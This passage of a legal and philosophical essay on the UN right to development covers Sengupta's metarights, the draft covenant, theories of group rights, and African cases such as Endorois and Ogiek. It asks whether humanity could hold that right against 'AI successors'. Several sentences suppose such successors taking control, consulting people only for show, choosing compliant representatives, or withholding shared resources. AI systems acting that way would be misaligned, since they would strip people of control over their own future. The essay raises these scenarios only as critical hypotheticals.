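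He used the right to food as an example. A UN committee had already explained in detail what that right requires of states, including giving people access to adequate food. But a government's ability to do so depends on what the country can grow or afford to import, which in turn depends on its taxes, trade and monetary policy. People also struggle to defend their access to food if they can't organise or get information. A right to a coordinated process covers all of these matters, few of which a lawyer would reach by looking at the right to food alone.

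This works only in part. Suppose a government pays for a food programme by closing rural clinics. Sengupta could say that it had failed to advance the right to development, but a critic could reply that closing the clinics already infringes the right to health. The right to development then adds little beyond a second description of the same wrong. It adds more where the government has not clearly infringed any single right, for example where it meets this year's targets for food, health and schooling by running down the resources it will need for next year's. People can then complain about the lack of a plan, which is hard to express as a complaint about food or health alone.

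Sengupta explained that complaint with an idea from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Some rights are impossible to fulfil at once. A very poor country may be unable to feed everyone this year, and Sengupta thought that a claim nobody could meet even in principle might be a worthy goal but could not be a right. Sen's solution was the "metaright". A metaright to freedom from hunger, for example, is a right to policies that genuinely aim to make the right to freedom from hunger achievable. People can hold this metaright today, even if freedom from hunger is years away, as long as someone can specify who has to do what. Such policies would often need outside help, so Sengupta proposed a "development compact" between poor countries and the international community to provide it.

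The metaright also partly answers the charge of vagueness. A government has plainly failed if it has no plan, or has one that assigns no responsibilities, and people can see this without agreeing on the ideal level of development. Similarly, humans could reasonably demand a programme from AI successors without first defining a flourishing civilisation.

Opinion is still divided on whether the right is clear enough. Mussi thinks that the 1986 wording is abstract and does not necessarily produce well-defined obligations. Members of the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, five independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council, say instead that the right's main characteristics follow clearly from article 1. In 2022 Mihir Kanade, then their chair, called the idea that the right is vague a myth.

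The Expert Mechanism is right that the elements are identifiable, but it is less clear how much of each a person can demand. Mussi points out that the Assembly left open whether participation means a share in the decision or only consultation, and she argues that participation is meaningful only if it could influence the result. The African Commission's test of process and outcome has a similar gap, since it sets no threshold for sufficient development. For humanity, the gap over participation would be worse, because AI successors could consult every person on Earth with almost no effort and then do what they had already decided to do.

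### Does development come before other rights?

The example above of a boom with censorship simplifies a real dispute. Some governments rank, or appear to rank, development ahead of other rights. At a UN event on 30 October 2026, the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei called subsistence and development "basic human rights of paramount importance". Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026) reports that he also wanted different types of rights to be given equal importance, and said there would be "no human rights to speak of" without development.

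These claims are hard to reconcile if "paramount" means higher in rank. A milder interpretation is that Sun meant people need food, clinics and schools before they can enjoy most of their rights, so a poor country should work on those first. Sengupta accepted much of this. He suggested starting with food, primary education and primary health care, and thought the order should depend on a country's circumstances and its government's priorities.

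He did not accept that working on one right first permits a government to violate another. He also noted in his sixth report that states can guarantee some civil and political rights whatever their means. Leaving a newspaper alone costs a poor government very little. Sun's remark that there are no rights to speak of without development is therefore too strong, at least for those rights.

States agreed at Vienna in 1993 that a lack of development does not justify restricting recognised human rights, and no major UN text on the subject reverses this. The argument continues, because a government that wants to restrict rights can nearly always claim that it is only postponing them. Bonny Ibhawoh, in *The Right to Development* (2011), finds that people have used the right both to resist an unequal world economy and to legitimise the agendas of states. AI successors could use it in the second way,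 by telling people that the decisions which would make everyone prosperous were too urgent or too complicated to share, and that participation would come later.

### What the draft covenant settles and avoids

*Draft international covenant on the right to development* (Akram, 2023) is clearest on priority among human rights. Zamir Akram, the Pakistani diplomat who chaired the Working Group, submitted the text to the Human Rights Council. He called it a "covenant" rather than a "convention", despite disagreement among his experts, to emphasise that there is "no priority between human rights". The two words have the same legal effect, but "covenant" put the text alongside the two covenants of 1966.

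Article 6 describes all human rights as "equally important" and requires states to realise development in conformity with all of them. Under article 3, promoting some rights "cannot justify the denial" of others. A government that adopted the treaty could not cite growth to justify closing newspapers, nor could a rich country cite its citizens' civil liberties to justify neglecting development.

This is still weaker than Sengupta's rule, because denying a right is more serious than letting it deteriorate. If school completion in a state fell from 75% to 70% while health improved, the state might not have breached article 3, but Sengupta would have said that the right to development had not advanced. The articles that define the right and the duty to fulfil it also contain no growth requirement.

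Article 4 does little to settle which of the four readings is right. It repeats the three verbs from 1986 and adds civil and environmental development to the list. Its second paragraph states a right to active, free and meaningful participation and to a fair distribution of benefits. That strengthens the process reading, but the drafters still did not specify whether participation includes the power to refuse. They came closer in article 3, under which individuals and peoples, as holders of the right, determine development priorities. If that principle applied to humanity, AI successors could not set humanity's priorities for it, even if they would choose wisely.

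Article 12 requires each state to take measures "with a view to progressively enhancing the right to development" and to ensure equal opportunity in access to basic resources, education, health services, food, housing, water and employment. As in the 1986 text, the stated aim is to enhance the right, which does not necessarily mean improving anyone's welfare. The list of services mostly restates existing economic and social rights, which would support a critic who thinks the right to development is redundant.

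The draft treaty supports the welfare reading least. It keeps "constant improvement" in the preamble but, unlike the 1986 Declaration, leaves it out of the articles that define the right and set out states' general obligations. Lawyers use a preamble to interpret a treaty, but a preamble does not usually create duties by itself. The Declaration therefore has better wording for claiming continuing improvement for humanity, but only the treaty would bind states.

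## Who can hold the right, and could humanity as a whole be a holder?

Under both the 1986 Declaration and the draft covenant, the holders of the right are persons and peoples, not humanity as a whole. Humanity comes closest to being a holder in the preamble of the draft that Akram submitted, which derives the right from "the inherent dignity of all members of the human family". That phrase refers to the dignity of each member, and in the same sentence the drafters assign the right to "all individuals and peoples". Anyone making a claim for humanity would have to show that humanity is a people, or resembles one in the relevant ways. Otherwise they would have to rely on the rights that persons and peoples already hold.

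### Persons, peoples and the states that act for them

An individual's right is the simplest kind. If officials bar a farmer from the meetings that allocate irrigation water, she has a complaint of her own, even if her neighbours do not object. A people's right is harder to specify, because no member can exercise it alone and no treaty defines "people".

The Expert Mechanism's study of the right's individual and collective sides, *Dimensions individuelles et collectives du droit au développement* (UN Human Rights Council, 2024), concluded that "a people" cannot have one definition, because groups claim the right in such different circumstances. During decolonisation, the whole population of a colony counted as a people. But many independent states contain several peoples, and in its opinion on whether Quebec could secede, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a people may be only part of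 a state's population.

In the experts' working answer, who counts as the people depends on whom a violation affects. If a foreign occupation or an abusive loan agreement harms a whole country's development, its entire population can count as the people. If the harm falls on a distinct group within the country, the people may be that group alone. The African Commission, for example, recognised the Endorois as a people although Kenya's government denied that they were one.

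There is also a list of features to look for, which experts drew up at a UNESCO meeting in November 1989. Members of a people share some or all of

- a common historical tradition,
- a racial or ethnic identity,
- cultural homogeneity,
- a language,
- religious or ideological affinities,
- a connection to a territory, and
- a common economic life.

The group must also be more than an association of individuals within a state, and must want to be a people or be aware of being one. The UNESCO experts added that it should "possibly" have institutions or other means of expressing its identity. The Expert Mechanism does not require every feature, but thinks that one or two are too few. For example, people in several countries who practise the same religion are not a people on that basis alone.

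Governments have their own reasons to care who counts as a people, since a state that recognises a people within its borders may worry that they will want to secede. The UN Human Rights Council's *Annual report of the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2024) summarises a discussion in New York that May, in which delegations asked what "peoples" meant and raised the need to balance self-determination against territorial integrity.

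The Expert Mechanism insists that states do not themselves hold the human right to development. They have what it calls derived rights, which they exercise for their citizens and peoples, much as a guardian can sue on behalf of a child. A government can therefore object if another state's policies obstruct its own people's development, but it may not use the right in a way that harms them. The draft covenant likewise has states make development policy "on behalf of the rights holders".

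### The fear of a people's right

Most of those who assert the right at the UN are governments. Peoples have no seats in the General Assembly, so a government can state what its people's development requires without consulting many of them.

Suppose a government wants to build a dam that will flood a valley. If only persons held the right to development, the villagers could invoke it and the government would have to answer them. If the nation holds it too, the government can invoke the nation's right and reply that the nation needs electricity. The villagers, and any newspaper that takes their side, then seem to be obstructing a human right.

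Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden abstained in 1986 partly because of this fear, and Western governments still have it. In November 2024 a committee of the General Assembly adopted another resolution on the right. Global Policy UN Watch's *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (2024) quotes the American delegate's objection that "states do not have human rights, they guarantee them to individual human beings". Hungary, speaking for the European Union, wanted every individual recognized as a rights holder "always and everywhere".

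The Expert Mechanism agrees with the American delegate about states, but does not think the right to development gives them human rights. On its account, the government with the dam has exceeded its derived right if it ignored the villagers, because it can exercise that right only for the population's benefit and on the basis of people's participation. Where a person's development and a people's development really conflict, the experts would apply the usual tests for restricting a human right. The restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out similar tests in *Yakye Axa v. Paraguay* (2005), a case about Indigenous claims to ancestral land that private owners also claimed.

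These rules would protect the villagers if someone independent applied them, but a government that abuses its people's right is unlikely to invite that. Some campaigners for individual freedoms, however, don't see the collective right as a threat. The Sexual Rights Initiative, in a statement to the Council titled *57th session of the Human Rights Council* (2024), accused many Global North states of "willful denial" of the right's collective dimensions.

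If humanity held the right, abuse of it would be harder to correct. A dissident whose government misuses a people's right can at least appeal to foreign governments, the foreign press or an international court. If a single body spoke for all of humanity, dissidents would have no human outsiders to appeal to.

### Donnelly's unicorn

In 1985, a year before the Declaration, the American political scientist Jack Donnelly published *In Search of the Unicorn*, an article that made the fear of abuse part of a much broader case against the right. He favoured both development and human rights, but he thought a human right to development was a bad way to connect them. The unicorn of the title is the right itself, which he thought lawyers were looking for even though it did not exist.

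Part of Donnelly's case is about the meaning of "human right", which he understood as a right a person has simply by being human. Only individual people are human beings, so only they can have such rights. A university or a nation may have other rights, but on this definition a human right of peoples makes little sense, and a human right of states even less.

Donnelly also objected to the moral arguments for the right. M'Baye and others had argued from justice and solidarity, but Donnelly answered that an action can be right without anyone having a right to it. A rich man may behave badly by giving nothing to charity, but no particular charity can demand his money. The UN Charter commits states to promote development, and the covenants protect food, education and other particular goods, but Donnelly did not think these together established a legal right to development. He expected repressive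 governments to exploit the idea and the campaign for it to distract people from rights that states had already accepted.

His definition of a human right is the part of his argument that least damages humanity's claim. It has the odd result that humanity, which consists entirely of human beings, could never have a human right. But if a group can have important rights under some other name, the name matters much less than whether AI successors would owe humanity anything. His moral objection is therefore much more serious, because open-ended development could be the best possible future for people even if they have no right to it.

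A common reply to those who deny that peoples have rights is that the law already recognises them. Mihir Kanade, who led the experts drafting the covenant on the right to development, made a version of this argument to the General Assembly's committee in October 2024. According to Global Policy UN Watch, he said that refusing to recognise the right's collective dimension was "a direct rejection of the very first article" of both 1966 covenants. That article says that all peoples have the right to self-determination, and that by virtue of it they "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, but article 1 is the same in both.

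Kanade's reply works well against anyone who says that human rights law has no room for peoples, but it does less to establish a right to development. The freedom to pursue something mainly protects against interference. A student who is free to pursue a law degree, for example, cannot insist that a law school admit her. Kanade had to rely on the UN Charter for the duty to cooperate. He also called the opposition a political stand meant to derail the process. That seems unfair to some opponents, since Finland's delegate gave detailed reasons of principle for the four Nordic abstentions in 1986.

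Even the freedom in article 1 would be valuable to people living alongside AI successors, because successors that respected it would not interfere with human choices. But humanity would have to count as a people to claim it.

### Two theories of group rights

Whether humanity could count morally, if not yet legally, depends on what it takes for a group to have a right. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz extended his interest-based account of rights to groups. He thought a collective right exists when three conditions hold:

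- some interest of human beings is reason enough to put another party under a duty;
- people have this interest as members of a group, and it is an interest in a public good, meaning one that members cannot enjoy separately; and
- no single member's interest in that good would be enough to justify the duty.

Self-determination fits this well. One citizen's interest in national independence can hardly oblige an empire to withdraw, but the interests of several million citizens might.

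Humanity seems to meet these conditions too. The good would be human control over civilisation's direction, which nobody can enjoy alone. A carpenter in Lima has some interest in this, because that direction will shape her life and her children's, but her interest alone is too slight to require AI successors to leave so much control to humans. The similar interests of eight billion people together make a much stronger case.

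If adding up interests were enough to create a duty, a billion people who would each mildly enjoy a spectacle might have a right that a few performers risk their lives to provide it. A supporter of Raz can answer that only serious interests should count, and that the duty-bearer's burden counts as well. Control over the future is surely a serious enough interest, but it is less clear that everyone shares it, since some people would prefer to let wiser systems decide. Raz's account concerns what is good for people and not only what they want, but the case for a right would be weaker if billions had reasonably concluded that control was not good for them.

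In *Human Rights, Group Rights, and Peoples' Rights* (1999), the British political theorist Peter Jones distinguished two conceptions of group rights. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and only they have moral standing. On the corporate conception, the group has moral standing of its own, distinct from its members', much as a company still owes its debts after all its shareholders have sold their shares. If a foreign army occupies a country, it wrongs the citizens jointly on the collective conception and the nation itself on the corporate one.

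A corporate right is more dangerous to individuals, because a government can set the nation's interest against theirs as though the nation were another person with greater needs. On the collective conception, only people's interests count, so a government building the dam would have to explain how millions of electricity users gain enough to justify what the villagers lose. The villagers' interests could still be outweighed by those of the users. Jones thought that peoples' rights on this conception were close in spirit to human rights. This also answers Donnelly, because the holders are still individual human beings.

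Humanity easily qualifies as a holder on the collective conception, which requires only that people share a suitable interest. On the corporate conception, humanity would also have to be shown to be an entity with its own standing. It has a continuous history that outlasts each generation, but it has never had the organisation that makes a company or a nation-state look like a single agent.

The corporate conception might also fail to protect individual people. If humanity held the right as a single entity, AI successors could allow only a million people to live, keep humanity's languages, science and art intact, and still claim that humanity was flourishing. A right held jointly by eight billion people would rule this out, because all of them would have a complaint.

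However, open-ended development mostly concerns people who are not born yet, and they cannot jointly hold a right before they exist, though an entity that persists through the generations could hold one. The collective conception therefore gives humanity a secure right for its present members, but it needs further argument to cover future ones.

### What humanity lacks

Humanity has few of the features on the UNESCO list. It has a territory, the Earth, and trade gives nearly everyone a common economic life. Its history is at best partly shared, since many societies had no contact with one another for thousands of years. It has no common language, religion, ethnic identity or culture. That makes two features, or three if the partly shared history counts, which is at or near the level the Expert Mechanism considers too low. Many people are aware of belonging to humanity, but few of them would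 call it their people.

Humanity also has no equivalent of the "representative institutions" through which the draft covenant requires states to consult Indigenous Peoples. The UN is the obvious candidate, but its members are states, and India and Tuvalu each have one vote in the General Assembly despite their very different populations.

A holder can have rights without being able to speak, as infants do. The lack of a representative becomes a problem when someone has to make a decision about the right. Suppose AI successors offered everyone two hundred years of healthy life if humanity gave up every place beyond Earth. Some people would accept at once and others would be appalled. If nobody had authority to answer for humanity, the successors could choose a group that agreed with them and treat its answer as humanity's.

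Humanity probably also lacks a shared will. People disagree about whether to hand over control to AI at all, so they are unlikely to form a single intention about what to ask for afterwards. Philosophers such as Preda think that only groups with collective decision procedures can have rights, which would rule humanity out for now. People could change that by setting up a procedure, and they would be wise to do so while they still control the institutions involved.

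Even if humanity is not a people, it could present itself as a very large class of persons. In its UN Human Rights Council study, the Expert Mechanism says that a group that is not a people can still claim the right to development as a group, for instance through a class action, when a policy affects many of its members. Such a claim would let people press their individual rights together, but it would not give them self-determination, which the law assigns to peoples.

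All the world's peoples could also press their separate rights at the same time. Each could demand control of its own territory and resources, and together they might protect most of what humans now have. But they would have a much weaker claim to things that belong to no single people, such as the atmosphere, the planets and the sun's energy. If AI successors kept those for themselves, humanity could have no room to grow even if every people had its sovereignty.

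### Would AI successors supply the boundary?

AI successors would give humanity its first outsiders, at least on the face of it.

Colonial history suggests that an outsider can largely create a people. Many colonies contained dozens of languages and ethnic groups within borders that Europeans had drawn. When their populations claimed independence, international law treated each colony as one people because of their common position under foreign rule. The Expert Mechanism reports that the African Commission has since included "collectively suffering from the deprivation of rights" in its list of the bonds that can make a people. If AI successors took away human control over the future, all humans would have lost the same thing to the same party, and would therefore be one people by the test of whom a violation affects.

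This argument assumes that it is clear who is human. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, shows that the answer depends on a theory of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, so a non-biological AI system cannot be one of us. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind. An AI system with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity might then count as one of us, provided that minds depend on how their states work and not on what they are made of. Sauchelli doubts that current systems qualify.

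Some definitions of "humanity" could already include AI successors. Sauchelli quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wants the term to cover any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. That might be sensible for discussing extinction, but it would defeat humanity's claim against AI successors. If the successors were part of humanity, their own growth would count as humanity's development, and they could satisfy humanity's right by looking after themselves.

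A claim for humanity therefore needs a narrower definition of humanity. Sauchelli considers one that covers *Homo sapiens* and any biological organisms properly related to it, such as a later species that descends from us and carries on our culture. This definition excludes AI systems, which allows humanity to have a claim against them. But it also excludes people who have uploaded their minds to computers, even though they might have been born human and still consider themselves human. A people can have some disputed members, as nations do, but the dispute would be sharper here because an upload might belong either to the group making the claim or to the group it is made against. Whether AI systems could themselves hold a right to development is a separate question.

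The line between humanity and outsiders could also be blurred. Humanity has a true outsider only if AI successors hold power in their own right. If a few company owners commanded the AI systems, the important division would be between those owners and everyone else, and ordinary human rights law, which deals with what people do to people, would fit better.

A common outsider also does not produce a common will. Colonial rulers often found local allies, and AI successors could do the same by offering some countries more than others. People might be even less united in response to benevolent successors, because those who are comfortable may not feel they have lost anything. The arrival of AI successors would probably supply the boundary and would make the shared interest easier to see, but humans would still have to choose representatives and form a common will.

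### Humanity in existing law

States have already referred to humanity in several legal texts, mostly about things that no country owns or can protect alone. Some of these texts give humanity rights, while others only express an interest that everyone shares.

The draft covenant on the right to development contains one of the weaker legal references to humankind. In its preamble, states acknowledge that realising the right is "a common concern of humankind", almost the same words they used for climate change in the preamble of the 1992 UN climate convention. Calling something a common concern implies that it is not purely a country's own business, so other states may legitimately raise it and should cooperate on it. The phrase does not give humankind a claim against anyone. If this draft became a treaty, the right would still be held by the individuals and peoples in article 4.

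A group of legal experts adopted the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* in February 2023 as a non-binding interpretation of existing law. The Principles argue that human rights treaties contain no time limit and therefore protect all present and future members of the human family. They list development and self-determination among the rights of future generations, and call on states to create ways of representing people who cannot yet speak for themselves.

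Even if people cannot have rights before they exist, they will have rights once they do, and present conduct can violate those rights in advance. Someone who hides a bomb with a hundred-year timer wrongs the people it kills, even if none of them had been born when he set it. This reasoning partly fills the gap in the collective conception, because it lets future people count without treating humanity as an entity. The Maastricht Principles describe future generations as persons, groups and peoples, so they recognise many future right-holders but do not include humanity itself among them.

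The best precedent for humanity as a holder is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, in which states expressly made mankind a holder of rights and gave it a representative. Under the convention, the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals are the "common heritage of mankind". Under article 137, all rights in those minerals are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica that regulates deep-seabed mining.

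Still, the precedent is limited. The rights cover only minerals in one part of the planet and bind only the parties to the convention, which the United States has never joined. The Authority's members are states and the European Union, so mankind's representative answers to governments. States also created the arrangement to restrain one another, and any outsider could say that it had never agreed.

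Even among states, it is uncertain how far the International Seabed Authority can act on mankind's behalf. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered who could claim compensation if mining damaged the deep seabed. It found nothing in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that explicitly entitled the Authority to do so, but said the Authority's duty to act for mankind arguably implied that power.

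## Can a court enforce the right?

A right is justiciable if a court or similar body can apply it to decide a case. Critics doubt that the right to development meets this standard. The best evidence comes from Africa, where article 22 of the African Charter makes the right binding and several communities and one state have invoked it against governments.

### Why judges might not be able to apply it

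A judge has to distinguish a breach from a disappointing result, which is hard because the right's content is vague. If a country's incomes stagnated for five years, a court would have to choose one of the four readings of the right before it could decide whether the government had breached it.

The right also has many duty-bearers. According to Mussi, most human rights bind mainly states, but individuals and the international community share responsibility for development too. Suppose a district has no clinic. The health ministry wasted part of its budget, a foreign lender demanded spending cuts, a mining company hid its profits from the tax office, and two donor countries cancelled their aid. The clinic might exist if any one of them had acted differently. A court can deal with several wrongdoers when each has broken a definite rule, but here it would first have to decide how much each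 owed.

Judges are also badly placed to set budgets. Money for the clinic has to be taken from something else, perhaps a school in another district, and the people who would lose it are not in court. In an essay published in 1978, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller called problems of this kind polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. A parliament can at least consider the whole budget, whereas a court usually hears two sides argue about one part of it. Voters can also replace members of parliament who choose badly.

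These objections apply to economic and social rights in general, but some courts have found a way around the objection about budgets. In 2000 South Africa's Constitutional Court decided a claim by Irene Grootboom and about 900 other people who lacked adequate housing. It held that the state's housing programme was unreasonable because it did nothing for people in desperate need, but left the government to work out how to change it. This is close to enforcing what Sengupta called a metaright, since the judges assessed the policy rather than the number of houses built. The method keeps judges out of budget decisions, but people who win may wait a long time for anything to change. Grootboom still had no permanent house when she died in 2008.

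Most of the successful African claims avoid the budget problem differently. They concern harm that governments did, such as evictions, more than services they failed to provide.

### The Endorois and Lake Bogoria

The Endorois had grazed cattle around Lake Bogoria, in Kenya's Rift Valley, for centuries. The land had green pasture and medicinal salt licks. The community held its rituals and annual festivals by the lake, where it believed the spirits of its dead lived on. In 1973 the government turned the area into a game reserve and began to remove the Endorois. They said officials had promised them fertile plots for 400 families, a quarter of the tourist revenue and 85% of the jobs in return, as the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights recorded in *Centre for Minority Rights Development v. Kenya* (2009). In 1986, 170 of the families received some money towards the cost of moving.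 According to the complaint, the authorities kept none of the other promises.

Before going to court, members of the Endorois community met President Daniel arap Moi, who was also their member of parliament, in December 1994. He told the local authority to honour the agreement, but the order had no effect, even when he repeated it a year later. The Endorois then sued two county councils and lost in Kenya's High Court in April 2002. The court held that creating the reserve had ended any legal claim to the land, and that the 1986 payments had settled whatever the authorities owed. According to the complainants, it also said that it could not consider a community's collective right to property.

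In 2003 Kenyan and international campaigners took the case (communication 276/2003) to the African Commission, a body of eleven independent experts that hears complaints under the African Charter. They argued that Kenya had violated article 22 by creating the reserve and by failing to involve the Endorois adequately in the development process.

Kenya replied that the Endorois elected councillors like everyone else, and that the full council had taken the decisions they complained about. The council spent the reserve's revenue on local projects, and the national government had introduced free primary education and a programme to raise rural incomes. Kenya also argued that communities in a democracy should contribute to the well-being of society at large, not only their own. This defence had some merit, because if a game reserve benefits a whole country, somebody has to give up land for it,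 and an elected council seems a reasonable body to choose the site.

To defeat the article 22 claim, Kenya had to pass both the procedural and the substantive parts of the Commission's test. Its schools and rural programmes were relevant only to the substantive part, so they would not have been enough to defeat the claim even if they had been very successful.

On choice, the Commission drew on Sengupta's argument that a state does not develop people by supplying houses and then telling them where to live. Some Endorois had tried to return to their old homes, but they met with violence and were removed again. The Commission thought the reserve could have increased their capabilities if they had been able to benefit from it, but the evictions left them no choice about where to live.

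The African Commission found that officials had presented the reserve as already decided. The community's representatives could not read the documents and understood land ownership very differently. Many families stayed until 1986 because they had not realised that the eviction was permanent. The government had also refused to register the Endorois Welfare Committee, the community's representative body, and the complainants alleged that officials instead picked individuals to consent on everyone's behalf.

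The Commission then set a general rule that the state must obtain the community's free, prior and informed consent, according to the community's own customs, before any project with a major impact on Endorois territory. This is much stronger than a duty to consult, because the community can refuse a project. It also goes further than the 1986 Declaration's wording on participation.

Kenya had left most of the Endorois on semi-arid land, without the salt licks or their old sources of clean water, and elders commonly reported losing more than half their cattle. The Commission said that giving the community food aid was not enough, because its capabilities and choices had to improve. It also said that the Endorois had a right to a fair share of the benefits from the reserve, and that they were not responsible for finding new pasture because the state had to create conditions favourable to their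 development. For that last point the Commission cited article 3 of the 1986 Declaration, using a non-binding text to help interpret a binding treaty.

Along with article 22, the Commission found violations of the Charter's articles on religion, property, culture and natural resources. It recommended that Kenya

- recognise the Endorois as owners and return their ancestral land,
- give them unrestricted access to the lake for grazing and religious rites,
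- compensate them for all their losses,
- pay them royalties from existing businesses and ensure that they benefit from jobs in the reserve, and
- register the Endorois Welfare Committee.

Article 22 added little to the remedies, since the rights to property and natural resources would have supported the return of the land and most of the compensation. It added more to the findings, because an owner who receives full payment for land usually has no further claim to shape what happens on it or to share in the profits. The Commission did not have to define how much development is enough. The Endorois had become poorer and nobody had given them a real say, so they would have won on almost any definition.

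This decision set out a test for breaches of the right to development. Nasirumbi (2020) calls it the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' first ruling on the right, but the Commission had already found breaches of article 22 in at least two earlier cases. Others have since relied on the decision, including the Kedong Maasai, who complained to the Commission in a later case that an economic zone had gone ahead without their participation or consent.

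The Commission's recommendations do not bind states as a court judgment does, and Kenya acted on few of them. In 2014 it appointed a task force with no Endorois members to study the decision. More than a decade after winning, the community had a registered committee but had not got its land back.

### The Ogiek and the Mau Forest

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can issue binding judgments. It had its first chance to apply article 22 to an Indigenous people in a case about the Ogiek, a traditionally forest-dwelling community of about 20,000, most of whom live in Kenya's Mau Forest. In October 2009, the Kenya Forest Service gave them 30 days to leave the forest. They complained to the African Commission, which took the case to the Court in July 2012. The Ogiek could not have taken it there themselves because Kenya has not accepted the Court's power to hear cases directly from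 individuals and campaign groups.

On 26 May 2017 the Court found that Kenya had violated seven articles of the Charter, including article 22. It explained the article 22 violation briefly. Kenya had harmed the Ogiek's economic, social and cultural development by repeatedly evicting them without effective consultation, and had failed to involve them actively in health, housing and other programmes that affected them. Kenya said it was protecting the forest, an important source of water, but the Court found that other settlers, government transfers of forest land and badly planned logging had done more damage than the Ogiek.

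Little improved for the Ogiek after this. Kenya set up a working group on the judgment but included no Ogiek representatives, according to *Kenya ordered to redress wrongs done to Ogiek indigenous minority*, an article on the news site JusticeInfo. In July 2020 the forest service evicted another 300 families.

In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v Kenya* (2022), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights awarded the Ogiek 157.85 million Kenyan shillings in reparations. It ruled on 23 June 2022, after delays that ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, attributes to the pandemic. The award included 57.85 million shillings for material harm, about $488,000 according to UN Geneva (2022), and 100 million for moral harm, meaning suffering and distress. The total comes to less than $70 for each Ogiek, though the Court wanted it to go into a community development fund rather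 than to individuals. The land mattered more than the money, and Kenya had two years to return it under collective title, according to Minority Rights Group's *Reparations at last*.

By this stage, the Court's orders were specific. It is easy to check whether a government has paid 157.85 million shillings, even if people can argue for decades about what development means. In June 2025 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held a hearing to find out what Kenya had done, and that December, in *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025), it went through its orders one by one.

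| What the Court ordered in 2022 | What it found in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pay 157.85 million shillings | Unpaid |
| Mark out Ogiek land and grant collective title | Not done |
| Start talks about leases and concessions on that land | Kenya had not begun to identify them |
| Fully recognise the Ogiek as an Indigenous people | Partly done, for example in the 2019 census |
| Consult the Ogiek on projects and on reparations | Some attempts, below the required standard |
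| Set up a development fund and a committee to run it | Not done |
| Publish the judgments | Not done |
| Report within a year | Nearly two years late |

Kenya admitted that it might not have complied with every order and gave several reasons, including that full compliance would need "considerable financial outlay within a constrained fiscal space". This is the same objection about budgets, but Kenya raised it after losing the case. The African Commission, arguing for the Ogiek, pointed out that publishing the judgments would have cost very little. A Kenyan campaign group had already published the orders in a national newspaper.

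Kenya also argued that many groups claimed to speak for the Ogiek and wanted different things. The Court did not accept this as an excuse for inaction, and repeated that Kenya should identify the land through a process that fully involved the Ogiek. Humanity is far more divided than the Ogiek, and AI successors could cite that disagreement as a reason to wait. Under the Court's approach, they would still have to consult people.

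The African Commission also told the Court that in November 2023 armed guards had burned houses and schools and evicted more than 700 Ogiek. It asked for an emergency order to prevent further harm. The Court refused, reasoning that full compliance with its earlier orders would make a new one unnecessary. That is true, but it was little comfort to the Ogiek, because Kenya had ignored those orders for three years. The Court did tell Kenya to stop undermining the judgments and to file another report within six months.

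In 2026, Kenya's National Treasury published draft regulations for an Ogiek Community Development Fund. Sayagie reports in *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* that the regulations would govern the Court's award. But on 4 September, OPDP, Land is Life and MADRE, one of them an Ogiek organisation, told a UN committee in their *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) that Kenya had still not fully implemented the judgments.

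A shortage of money is now a weaker explanation for this. According to allAfrica's *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each* (2026), Kenya paid 2.6 billion shillings in August 2026 to 13,000 people it had removed from the Mau Forest. The total is about sixteen times the Ogiek award, but the payments do not count as compliance because they went to individuals and not into the fund the Court had ordered.

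The Court cannot collect the money itself. It reports disobedient states to the African Union's Assembly, where other governments decide how hard to press them. Kenya has some reason to care what its neighbours think, but AI successors might have none. A court that ruled for humanity would therefore need a means of enforcement that people had secured before AIs took power.

### Claims about war and about budgets

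The right has also supported a claim by one state against others. In 1999 the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained to the African Commission that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had invaded its eastern provinces in 1998, and that their troops had killed and raped civilians and looted minerals there. The Commission ruled in 2003 that the three states had violated many articles of the Charter. It found that they had also violated the Congolese people's right to development by depriving them of control over their natural wealth. It called on the three states to withdraw and recommended that they pay reparations to the Congolese state on behalf of the victims.

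This shows that a state's duties under article 22 can extend beyond its borders, which matters if the right is to restrain powerful outsiders. But the duty at issue was to refrain from plunder, which other rules of international law already forbade. In February 2022 the International Court of Justice did order Uganda to pay the Congo $325 million, including $60 million for looted or damaged natural resources, and Uganda began paying that year. But the award rested mainly on the law of armed force and occupation, and the court made no finding about the right to development.

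In May 2009 the Commission found that Sudan had violated article 22 through its military campaign against the people of Darfur, which drove them from their homes and interrupted their work and their children's schooling. In a decision published in 2024, it found that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had also violated the article by expelling the Batwa people from a national park. In all these cases the state had used force or taken something away.

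The claim that failed, *Kevin Mgwanga Gunme v. Cameroon*, was about spending. In this case, also decided in May 2009, members of Cameroon's English-speaking minority complained that the government had neglected their two regions for decades. The African Commission accepted that they were a people and could claim a people's rights. But Cameroon produced figures showing how it had allocated its development money, and the Commission found no violation of article 22. It reasoned that a poor state must invest its resources as well as it can, but that spending may still not reach every area to everyone's satisfaction, and that grievances about this were not enough to establish a breach.

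The Commission did find that Cameroon had violated article 19, on the equality of peoples, by moving businesses and economic projects to French-speaking regions, and it recommended a more equitable distribution of national projects. So judges can object when a government spends unequally for a bad reason, but they are much more reluctant to say that it has spent too little.

Cameroon's defence succeeded partly because the country was poor. AI successors that held most of the world's resources could hardly plead scarcity, and would need another reason for leaving human regions undeveloped. Humanity's claim would therefore face one less obstacle, but a court would still have to decide how much the successors should spend.

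### What the draft covenant's bodies could do

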